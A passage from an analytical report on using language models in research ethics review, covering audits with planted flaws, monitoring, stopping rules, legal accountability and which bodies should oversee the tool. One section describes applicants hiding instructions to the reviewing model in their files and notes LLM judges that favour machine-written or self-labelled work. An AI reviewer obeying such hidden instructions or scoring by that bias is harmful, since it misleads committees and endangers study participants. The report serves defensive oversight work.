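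Some apparent disagreement comes from the form of the question. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three reasons why raters differ: they may interpret the task differently, lose concentration, or have to pick one answer when they think two are reasonable. For the third, the paper proposes letting raters mark every answer they consider reasonable. In a case study on toxic comments, the usual method of choosing an LLM judge picked one that performed 34 percent worse than the one this approach selected. Part of that result rests on assumptions about what the raters would have marked, because the original data recorded only one choice per rater.

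For the opioid study, members could mark whether each of the three outcomes (approval, changes or refusal) would be reasonable. Suppose all ten consider both approval and changes reasonable, but five pick each when forced to choose. The forced answers look like a deep split, although nobody objects to either outcome. The model should get full credit for recommending either one, and none for recommending refusal.

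An archive seldom contains opinions from the same committees on every protocol. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for such cases. It needs at least three human opinions on each item, and about 100 items are often enough. A computer repeatedly draws three of the opinions on each item, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures how much disagreement within the group rises. The model passes if the rise is less than about 10 percent. An earlier version, *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), compares the model with each human annotator separately, so it needs the same people to judge every item.

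Omar and colleagues' standard test rewards a model for raising agreement, which is the wrong incentive on value questions, so they also provide a stricter form that a model fails if agreement rises too much. If the committees' agreement were 0.286, the kappa that Angell and colleagues reported, the model would have to keep it between about 0.21 and 0.36. A model that always gave the majority's decision could push agreement above that range and fail. Angell and colleagues had only 18 applications, and the office would need a much larger archive for this test.

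A model can also agree with a group overall but disagree with some of its members. On a set of judgments about chatbot safety, four models passed Omar and colleagues' test overall, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters. An ethics office could run the test separately for scientists and for community members, whose views a scientific majority on the committee might otherwise outweigh.

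Finally, someone should read the system's comments. Where committees disagree, the comment should mention this and give the main reason on each side. It should not present a settled question, such as whether to encrypt recordings of teenagers discussing drugs, as controversial.

### Step 4: Monitor the system in use

The tests in step 3 examine the model mostly on its own, but its effect on committee members appears only when they use it. If the office already hides the model's output on a random fifth of protocols to get independent feedback, those protocols can also serve as a comparison group. Random selection matters because a chair might pick the easy protocols. To keep participants in these studies equally protected, staff can open the model's list after the vote but before the decision letter goes out, and return any critical problem to the committee.

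A committee that considers six studies a month would review only about 14 a year this way, too few to show much. Ten such committees that pooled their results would have about 144. They could compare these reviews with the ones done with the model's help, looking at the problems members found, the determinations they made and the time they took.

Some members may use a model on the comparison protocols anyway. The two groups will then look more alike, so the office will underestimate the model's effect. The review form in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), a randomized experiment at a machine-learning conference, includes an item on compliance with the conference's policy on language models. An ethics office could add a similar item to its form, though an anonymous survey might get more honest answers.

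The office should also track the share of confirmed problems that members find before they open the model's list. It would need about 42 confirmed problems from each period to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in that share from 70 percent to 40 percent.

The office should repeat the planted-flaw and matched-pair tests after every update to the model, its instructions or its document store. It should also run a small fixed set of cases every week to catch updates the provider did not announce. It should keep some test cases secret from the vendor, who might otherwise adjust the system to pass them, and replace old cases regularly.

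When members reject the model's advice, they should record what they rejected and why. A low rejection rate is hard to interpret on its own, because it could mean that the model is good or that nobody is checking. Members should also log problems they found that the model missed. Each can become a new test case, which over time makes the planted flaws more like real ones.

### Applications written to please the model

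Researchers will learn which applications the system tends to approve. Some may only tidy their wording, while others may describe a risky procedure in reassuring terms or hide instructions to the model in the file. Machine-learning conferences already face this problem. One of them, ICLR 2026, classes hidden instructions aimed at models as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). An ethics office could adopt the same rule and give the model only the text a human reader can see.

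A system may also favor machine-written applications without anyone trying to deceive it. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that models judging summaries preferred machine-written ones to human-written ones, even when a different model had written them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) also found that models generally preferred machine-written text, but did not detect an extra preference for their own. The advantage may therefore remain even if the reviewing model comes from a different company than the one researchers write with.

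Labels can add to the problem. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which models gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. The preference for their own work disappeared when the researchers removed the labels. An office can easily remove any mention of the writing tool before the model reads an application.

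To test whether the system favors a particular writing style, the office can take a protocol that a researcher wrote unaided, have a model polish the prose, and check that the facts are unchanged. The system should raise the same concerns about both versions. The office should also test resubmissions, because reviewers in the *LLM-REVal* (2025) simulation rewarded revised papers more than they should have. It could resubmit a flawed protocol with a polite cover letter and new wording, but leave the flaw, such as an unencrypted laptop, in place.

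### Results that should stop use

The committee should decide in advance which audit results would lead it to limit or stop using the system, because after a year of relying on it, members will have reasons to explain away a bad result.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The system exposes confidential files | Stop all use at once |
| The upper bound for critical misses is above the limit set in step 1 | Do not use it for that kind of study |
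| A new version repeatedly misses a critical flaw that the old one found | Go back to the old version, or stop if it is no longer available |
| The provider changes the model before the office can test it | Suspend use until the tests are done |
| Objections depend on participants' race, and fresh matched pairs confirm it | Stop showing members that kind of comment |
| Members find far fewer problems on their own than they used to | Withhold the lists until they read carefully again |

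Chance alone will trigger some of these rules if the office checks often enough. A monthly test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm has a 46 percent chance of raising at least one in a year. The office should therefore confirm statistical findings, such as a racial difference between matched pairs, on new cases before it takes permanent action. A leaked file or a repeated critical miss needs no confirmation. The committee must also keep enough staff and skill to review studies without the system, so that stopping it is practical.

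### What an audit cannot establish

Planted flaws cover only the dangers that someone thought of. If the reviewer catches all 300, the 1 percent upper bound on its miss rate applies only to flaws of the same kinds, and a new type of study may bring risks that nobody on the panel has seen. An audit also cannot show that participants are safer, because serious harm is too rare for one institution to measure a change.

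Any test that uses human judgment as its standard will also miss the errors that people and models share. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limitation. Comparing the model with a wider range of people helps only if some of them recognize the error.

If an office had audited a model in 1985 using flaws graded by leading experts, the panel would probably have considered it a critical flaw if an early drug trial included women who could become pregnant, and a model that raised no objection would have failed the audit.

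## Deciding who answers for the system

An audit protects participants only if somebody acts on the results. Suppose a test shows that the model all ten committees use fails to flag recordings stored on unencrypted laptops. The committees could stop using it, the vendor could repair it, and a regulator could warn everyone else who relies on it. Unless they have agreed beforehand who does what, each may wait for the others. The law is fairly clear about who may approve a study but doesn't specify who is responsible for most of these other duties.

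### Who may make a determination

US rules effectively reserve determinations for people. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), committee members vote at full meetings, and the chair or another member conducts expedited review. Outside "individuals" with special expertise may only advise. The FDA's rules for drug and device research, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), have the same voting requirements. A model can therefore inform a determination in either kind of review but cannot lawfully make one.

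These rules control who votes, but not how closely voters read the file. A board with the minimum of five members can meet with three, and two of those three can approve a study. If both have read only the model's summary, the vote still meets the attendance rules. A regulator might object that the board had not really reviewed the study, but it is unclear how much of the file the law requires members to read.

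The legal limits are weakest for exempt studies, because the Common Rule does not specify who decides that a study is exempt. In 2015 the agencies revising the rule proposed an online tool that would have made this decision from researchers' answers to questions, but they left it out of the final version. An institution could probably let a model classify simple studies as exempt without breaking the rule, except where an exemption requires a limited review by the committee. But a wrong exemption ends most scrutiny of a study, so an institution has good reason to be stricter than the law.

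The *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), which took effect on 28 April, requires at least five members to attend a meeting, including the chair and a lay member. A committee may consult specialist referees, who advise but take no part in the decision, and the minutes must record their advice. Committees could sensibly treat a model's output the same way.

The policy document for British committees does not mention AI. It allows a committee to delegate its functions only to chairs, sub-committees of members, and staff. Members must use their own "experience and ethical judgement", so a member who simply passed on a model's opinion would not meet this requirement. Staff have slightly more freedom to use a model. After the full committee has given a provisional opinion, it can let a staff member decide the final one, and a model could help that person check whether the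 researchers have answered every question.

For drug trials, the EU's Clinical Trials Regulation leaves the composition of ethics committees to national law, but it requires several suitably qualified people to assess each application together, with at least one layperson taking part. National rules govern most other research.

The EU AI Act probably does little to settle who is accountable for an automated ethics review. Its strictest duties apply mainly to AI in regulated products and to a list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, school admissions and asylum decisions. Research ethics review is not on the list. The developer of a general-purpose model must give technical documentation to companies that build on it, but the act gives an ethics committee no matching right to see the documentation. European data protection law gives people a limited right not to face fully automated decisions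 that significantly affect them, but it is uncertain whether a researcher could use that right to contest an automated refusal of ethics approval.

### What official guidance covers

Most official guidance covers how committees should review studies of AI. For example, SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) discusses when collecting data to train AI counts as research on people. In November 2025 Seah told Kusterbeck that no framework specifically addressed the use of generative AI in ethics review itself. WHO's chapter has since begun to address it, but committees are not required to follow the chapter.

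The UK's Health Research Authority (HRA) looked into the question early. The HRA (2024) described a trial of AI in parts of its review process, using past applications with the applicants' permission, and said it hoped for a larger pilot in 2025. Its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), published in May, mentions neither. Three government ministers had asked for the plan, according to the HRA's *New two-year plan to support safe use of AI in UK health* (2026).

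In the plan, the HRA promises to clarify when developing AI counts as research, how researchers may use AI to find participants, and what they may use it for when writing protocols and consent material. It also promises to help committees review AI studies consistently. None of the deliverables concerns committees' own use of AI. The HRA's *News and updates* (2026) lists a new AI study with the University of Bristol, dated 16 November, but it is unclear from the title whether the study concerns ethics review.

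The clearest official warning comes from the European Research Area Forum, which includes EU member states and research organizations. In May 2026 it released the third version of its guidelines on generative AI in research. *Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026), a newsletter article for ethics review professionals, summarizes them. The guidelines advise against substantial use of generative AI in evaluating research proposals, because models make mistakes that could be unfair to applicants and because uploading unpublished work can expose it.

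The advice is not binding, and it is meant for researchers, research organizations and funders, not ethics committees. A university could still reasonably apply it to ethics applications, since these also contain unpublished work. The newsletter article also promotes a framework for reviewing AI studies, so its complaint that committees lack practical guidance is not impartial.

Universities have adopted very different policies on using AI in ethics review. Newcastle University's *Ethics Guidance Note* (May 2025) tells reviewers that AI tools are "not appropriate" for ethics review, mainly because of confidentiality and data protection. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* (2025) reports that the review office uses AI daily to help draft feedback and other materials. The two policies may conflict less than they seem to, because drafting a clearer letter is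 different from judging a protocol. But Newcastle also accepts that one version of Microsoft's Copilot meets its data protection requirements. Once a secure tool is available, a ban based on confidentiality offers little guidance, and the university would need to decide what the tool may do.

Harvard Catalyst's *Educational Resources* are more practical and include guides to recruiting and training an AI specialist as a committee member or outside adviser. The specialist could also advise on whether the office itself should use AI, for instance to screen applications. The specialist could ask a vendor better questions than most committee members could, but would not necessarily be an expert on undue influence.

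Hosseini and colleagues call for guidance written specifically for oversight committees. Three of them work for Advarra, a company that sells ethics review, and another advises the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP), which accredits many of Advarra's competitors and customers. Advarra promotes the paper in *New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight* (2026). The paper's warnings against handing decisions to AI partly conflict with a commercial board's interest in cheap review. However, a large company can follow detailed rules more easily than a university office with one employee, so small offices and participants should also help write them.

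### Six bodies that could oversee the system

Someone has to watch the model after committees adopt it. The table compares six candidates, and its entries are rough judgments about typical cases.

| Body | Expertise | Independence | Access to the model | View across committees | Accountability to participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Ethics and local facts, seldom AI | Good, unless members defer to the model | Output only | Its own cases | Duty to protect them, but they cannot remove members |
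| Institution | Can hire specialists | Limited, because studies bring in money | What the contract allows | Its own committees | They can sue it |
| Accreditor | Review procedures | Limited, because it depends on fees | None by default | Many institutions | Very little |
| National regulator | Law and review, little AI | Good from vendors, less so from politicians | Only with new powers or by agreement | Potentially all | Through elected government |
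| Developer or vendor | Best on the model | Poor | Full | All its customers | Usually none, since its contract is with the institution |
| Independent auditor | Testing | Depends on who pays | By agreement | Its clients | None unless it publishes |

The column showing the view across committees matters most for shared error. Suppose 200 committees use one model and each reviews 60 studies a year, about six at each of the ten yearly meetings that British committees hold. If one study in 50 has a critical flaw, the committees receive 240 such studies a year, and a model that misses 10 percent of critical flaws will miss 24. Members who find 70 percent of the flaws the model misses will catch about 17 of them.

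That is about one catch per committee every 12 years, too few for any committee to see a pattern. A body that collected reports from all 200 would receive 17 in the first year. If members had come to rely on the model and found only 20 percent of the flawed studies it missed, the body would receive about five reports, and about 19 of those studies would go ahead.

Only a regulator or the vendor is likely to have a view that wide. The vendor could correct the model fastest but has a commercial reason to describe a pattern as a few isolated mistakes. In Britain the HRA already trains committee members, writes their procedures, audits and accredits committees, and handles some appeals, so it would be a natural body to receive the reports. But it is less independent of government policy. The HRA's AI plan opens by calling economic growth a top government priority, and a regulator under pressure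 to speed up research may hesitate to suspend a tool that makes review faster.

US regulators would have much less to build on. The FDA requires a board to report within 30 days if it begins to review a new type of product, such as food additives, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The FDA's registration rules don't require a board to disclose whether it uses a language model. OHRP can act against institutions and boards, but it has little authority over a software company that only supplies a tool.

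In its 2022 recommendations, SACHRP argued that many harms from research using AI extend beyond any one institution, and that leaving each institution to handle them would create a patchwork of protections. The same argument applies to a model that hundreds of institutions share. In the meantime, an accreditor could help by asking boards about AI during its visits. It accredits few boards, but they include the large commercial ones that review a substantial share of drug trials.

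### Commercial boards and the freedom to choose among them

Seah expects commercial boards to be the first to adopt generative AI for review, because they have the money to build such systems quickly. They also handle a growing share of research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, reports that independent boards' share of investigational drug research rose from 25 percent in 2012 to 48 percent in 2021. A model that one of these boards adopted could therefore affect many studies without any regulator deciding to standardize review.

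IFP wants to give academic researchers the same access to these boards that drug companies have. Under its proposal, federally funded researchers could choose any properly constituted and registered board, and their institution would have to accept that board's ethical judgment. Institutions could no longer hide the cost of their own boards in general overheads, so researchers could compare prices. IFP argues that competition would make boards faster and more careful.

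Approval under the present system can be slow. In one case IFP describes, a study of stored samples took two and a half years to get approval. An independent board, shown an anonymous description, thought the study would almost certainly be exempt and estimated that the work would take a week and cost $1,105. IFP also cites a flu vaccine trial in which approval took an average of 81 days at hospitals that relied on a central board and 121 days at the others. That result supports central review more directly than it supports letting researchers choose the board. IFP's own comparison of review times is weaker evidence because it compares one veterans' hospital's figures from 2009 to 2011 with those of one commercial board.

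University boards have conflicts of interest too. In 1999, Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at a university. The lead researcher had a financial interest in a company that stood to benefit, and the university depended on that company for research funding. A board outside the university would at least have been free of those ties.

A commercial board depends for its income on the researchers who choose it. Researchers can easily compare boards on speed and price, but participants, who may be harmed if a board misses a danger, have no say in the choice. If a board charges a flat fee, every hour that members spend reading reduces its profit. A model makes it easier to cut those hours because the board can still send a long, well-written letter. Researchers could also learn which board's model tends to accept their kind of study, and choose that board.

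IFP answers that regulators and accreditors would punish careless boards, whose reputations would also suffer. It also points out that nobody has shown university boards to be ethically better. That is fair, but one of the three commercial boards in GAO's undercover test approved the dangerous device. The investigators also registered an invented board, so registration alone is a poor qualification. IFP suggests that agencies could require accreditation, which would help.

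With a shared model, the riskiest part of the proposal is the limit on an institution's power to refuse a study. At present, a university can refuse to host a study that an outside board has approved. IFP would let it refuse only for reasons such as missing staff or equipment, and ethical objections would go to federal regulators as a complaint. The study would pause during the complaint, which is a real safeguard. But the university would have less reason to look for problems it could not act on itself, so one board's model might be the only check that could catch a flaw before it affected participants.

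IFP also proposes a public register of boards with quality measures. If these included results from planted-flaw tests, with and without the board's model, researchers and institutions could compare boards on something better than speed. It would be prudent to publish these results before introducing free choice of board.

### Confidentiality and disclosure

In its guidance for volunteers, the HRA tells committee members to keep applications confidential and not to hold on to them longer than necessary (HRA, 2026). The guidance does not mention AI, but pasting a protocol into a public chatbot would presumably break both rules. Even observers of British committees must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they receive no application documents. A vendor whose model processes the entire file should face terms at least as strict, including a ban on using the file for training without permission.

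Committees have begun to ask researchers about AI. Kusterbeck reports that the board at Emplify Health-Gundersen, a US health system, added questions to its application form about whether AI helped write the protocol. Practice elsewhere is uneven, and *Generative AI in animals in science*, an official letter to the British minister Lord Hanson, describes a lack of clear rules for documents submitted for ethical review of animal experiments.

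Researchers are entitled to similar openness from the committee. The decision letter could name the model and version, describe what the model did, and identify any demand that came from it. In the opioid study, a researcher who learned that the objection to the $150 payment came from the model could ask whether any committee member had independently reached the same view. The committee would still have to defend the objection on its merits.

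Telling participants about the model is less straightforward. A sentence about software would lengthen a consent form that many people already find hard to read, and few could act on the information. British committees publish a summary and outcome for every study they review, and could add a line about the model. Journalists, patient groups and researchers could then find all the studies whose reviews relied on a faulty version.

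### Liability and appeal

Suppose a laptop with the opioid interviews is stolen, a recording leaks, and a school expels one of the teenagers. Neither the model nor the committee had flagged the laptop. The teenager's family would probably sue the researchers and their university first, because they stored the recording badly. IFP argues that legal claims in human research almost always arise from how researchers carry out a study. If so, fear of lawsuits will do little to make boards or vendors test their models.

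Under agreements for single-committee review, a reviewing board that consulted a model would remain responsible for the ethical decision. In Britain, the authorities that appoint committee members protect them from personal liability for their opinions. That is reasonable for volunteers, but the authorities should clarify whether the protection still applies if a member puts a confidential file into an unapproved chatbot.

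Recovering money from the vendor is harder, since software contracts commonly limit what a supplier must pay. New EU product liability rules, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured participant might use them against a vendor, but would have to show that the model was defective and that the defect caused the injury. Causation would be difficult to prove if members also read the protocol and missed the problem. An institution should at least keep the model's output and version number with each file. Without them, nobody could tell whether the model missed the laptop or members ignored the warning.

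A researcher whose study is refused needs someone to appeal to. EU law requires member states to provide an appeal when an ethics committee's negative opinion blocks a drug trial, and Britain has an appeals process, but US boards generally have no formal one. Appeals matter more when committees use a model, because a researcher can no longer assume that another committee would judge the study differently. If the committee hearing the appeal reads the same model's advice, it may repeat the original mistake, so it should decide without seeing any of that model's output.

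Appeals also correct only wrongful refusals, because a researcher can contest a refusal but the teenagers who might join a wrongly approved study don't know the study exists. British committees may reconsider a favorable opinion when new information arrives. If a model is found to routinely miss unencrypted recordings, that should count as new information about every study the model helped to approve.

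### A division of duties

Even without AI, researchers and committees can each leave responsibility to the other. Thomas Harter, who chairs the Emplify Health-Gundersen board, told Kusterbeck that researchers count on the board to catch errors, while the board counts on researchers to have a sound study. A model gives both of them something else to rely on. A workable division of responsibility therefore has to name, for each kind of failure, one body that answers for it.

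| Body | Main duties | Answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Reads the protocol before the model's comments, decides in its own words, reports what the model missed | The determination in each study |
| Institution | Chooses the tool, secures the right to test it, records the version used for each study | A poor choice of tool and leaked files |
| Vendor | Announces changes in advance, tells every customer about known weaknesses, gives auditors access | Defects it knew about or should have found |
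| Independent auditor | Runs secret tests and publishes the results | The quality of those tests |
| Accreditor | Checks that committees follow these procedures | Accrediting institutions that do not |
| National regulator | Collects reports of misses, orders tests, suspends a faulty version | Patterns that cross committees |

In the opioid example, one of the ten committees notices the unencrypted laptop, adds it to its letter and reports that the model missed it. The regulator finds 16 similar reports and asks the auditor to test the model on 60 protocols with the same kind of flaw. The model misses the flaw in 25 of them. The vendor must then warn all 200 committees. They use their records to find the approved studies that were reviewed with this version and ask those researchers how they store recordings. A suspension can cover only this task, so that committees can keep using the model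 to check consent forms.

The auditor's fee should come from a levy on all vendors, and the regulator should assign the auditor. If each vendor hired its own, auditors would compete for vendors' business much as commercial boards compete for researchers. The regulator also needs the legal power to demand access to a model from a company that conducts no research, which few regulators, if any, now have. Until then, large institutions could write similar terms into a joint contract, because a vendor that could ignore one small university would be less willing to lose a hundred customers.

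### Could central testing standardize review anyway?

The most serious objection is that this arrangement could create the uniformity it is supposed to control. Vendors would adjust their models to pass the auditor's tests, and over time models from different companies would become good at the same things and miss whatever the tests left out. An error in the official tests could affect every committee in the country, not just one vendor's customers. If the regulator also decided that paying teenagers $150 was a critical flaw, no committee could buy a model that rated it differently.

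Part of the answer is to let the regulator suspend a model only for failures on facts and rules, such as missing a statute or an unprotected recording. For value questions, the auditor could publish how each model tends to judge and let committees choose which to use. People will dispute the boundary between the two, as they do for minimal risk, so the regulator should have to give public reasons whenever it treats a disputed question as settled.

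Two auditors with separate test sets would help as well. If each set omitted one in five important kinds of danger, and the omissions were independent, only one in 25 would be missing from both. The auditors would read much of the same literature, so their omissions would overlap more and the real benefit would be smaller.

A regulator could also pay some committees to work without a model. In a system of 200 committees, 20 could work this way, and if each reviewed 60 studies a year, together they would review 1,200. They would keep the skills that others might lose, and they could hear appeals from researchers whose applications had gone through a model. Regularly comparing their objections with those of the other 180 committees might reveal a danger that no test designer had thought of.

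Participants in those 1,200 studies might get weaker protection if the model is better than people at finding certain flaws. Opening the model's list after the vote, as in the audit, would reduce that risk but gradually teach members what the model looks for. These committees would also receive applications drafted with AI, so they could not avoid its influence entirely.
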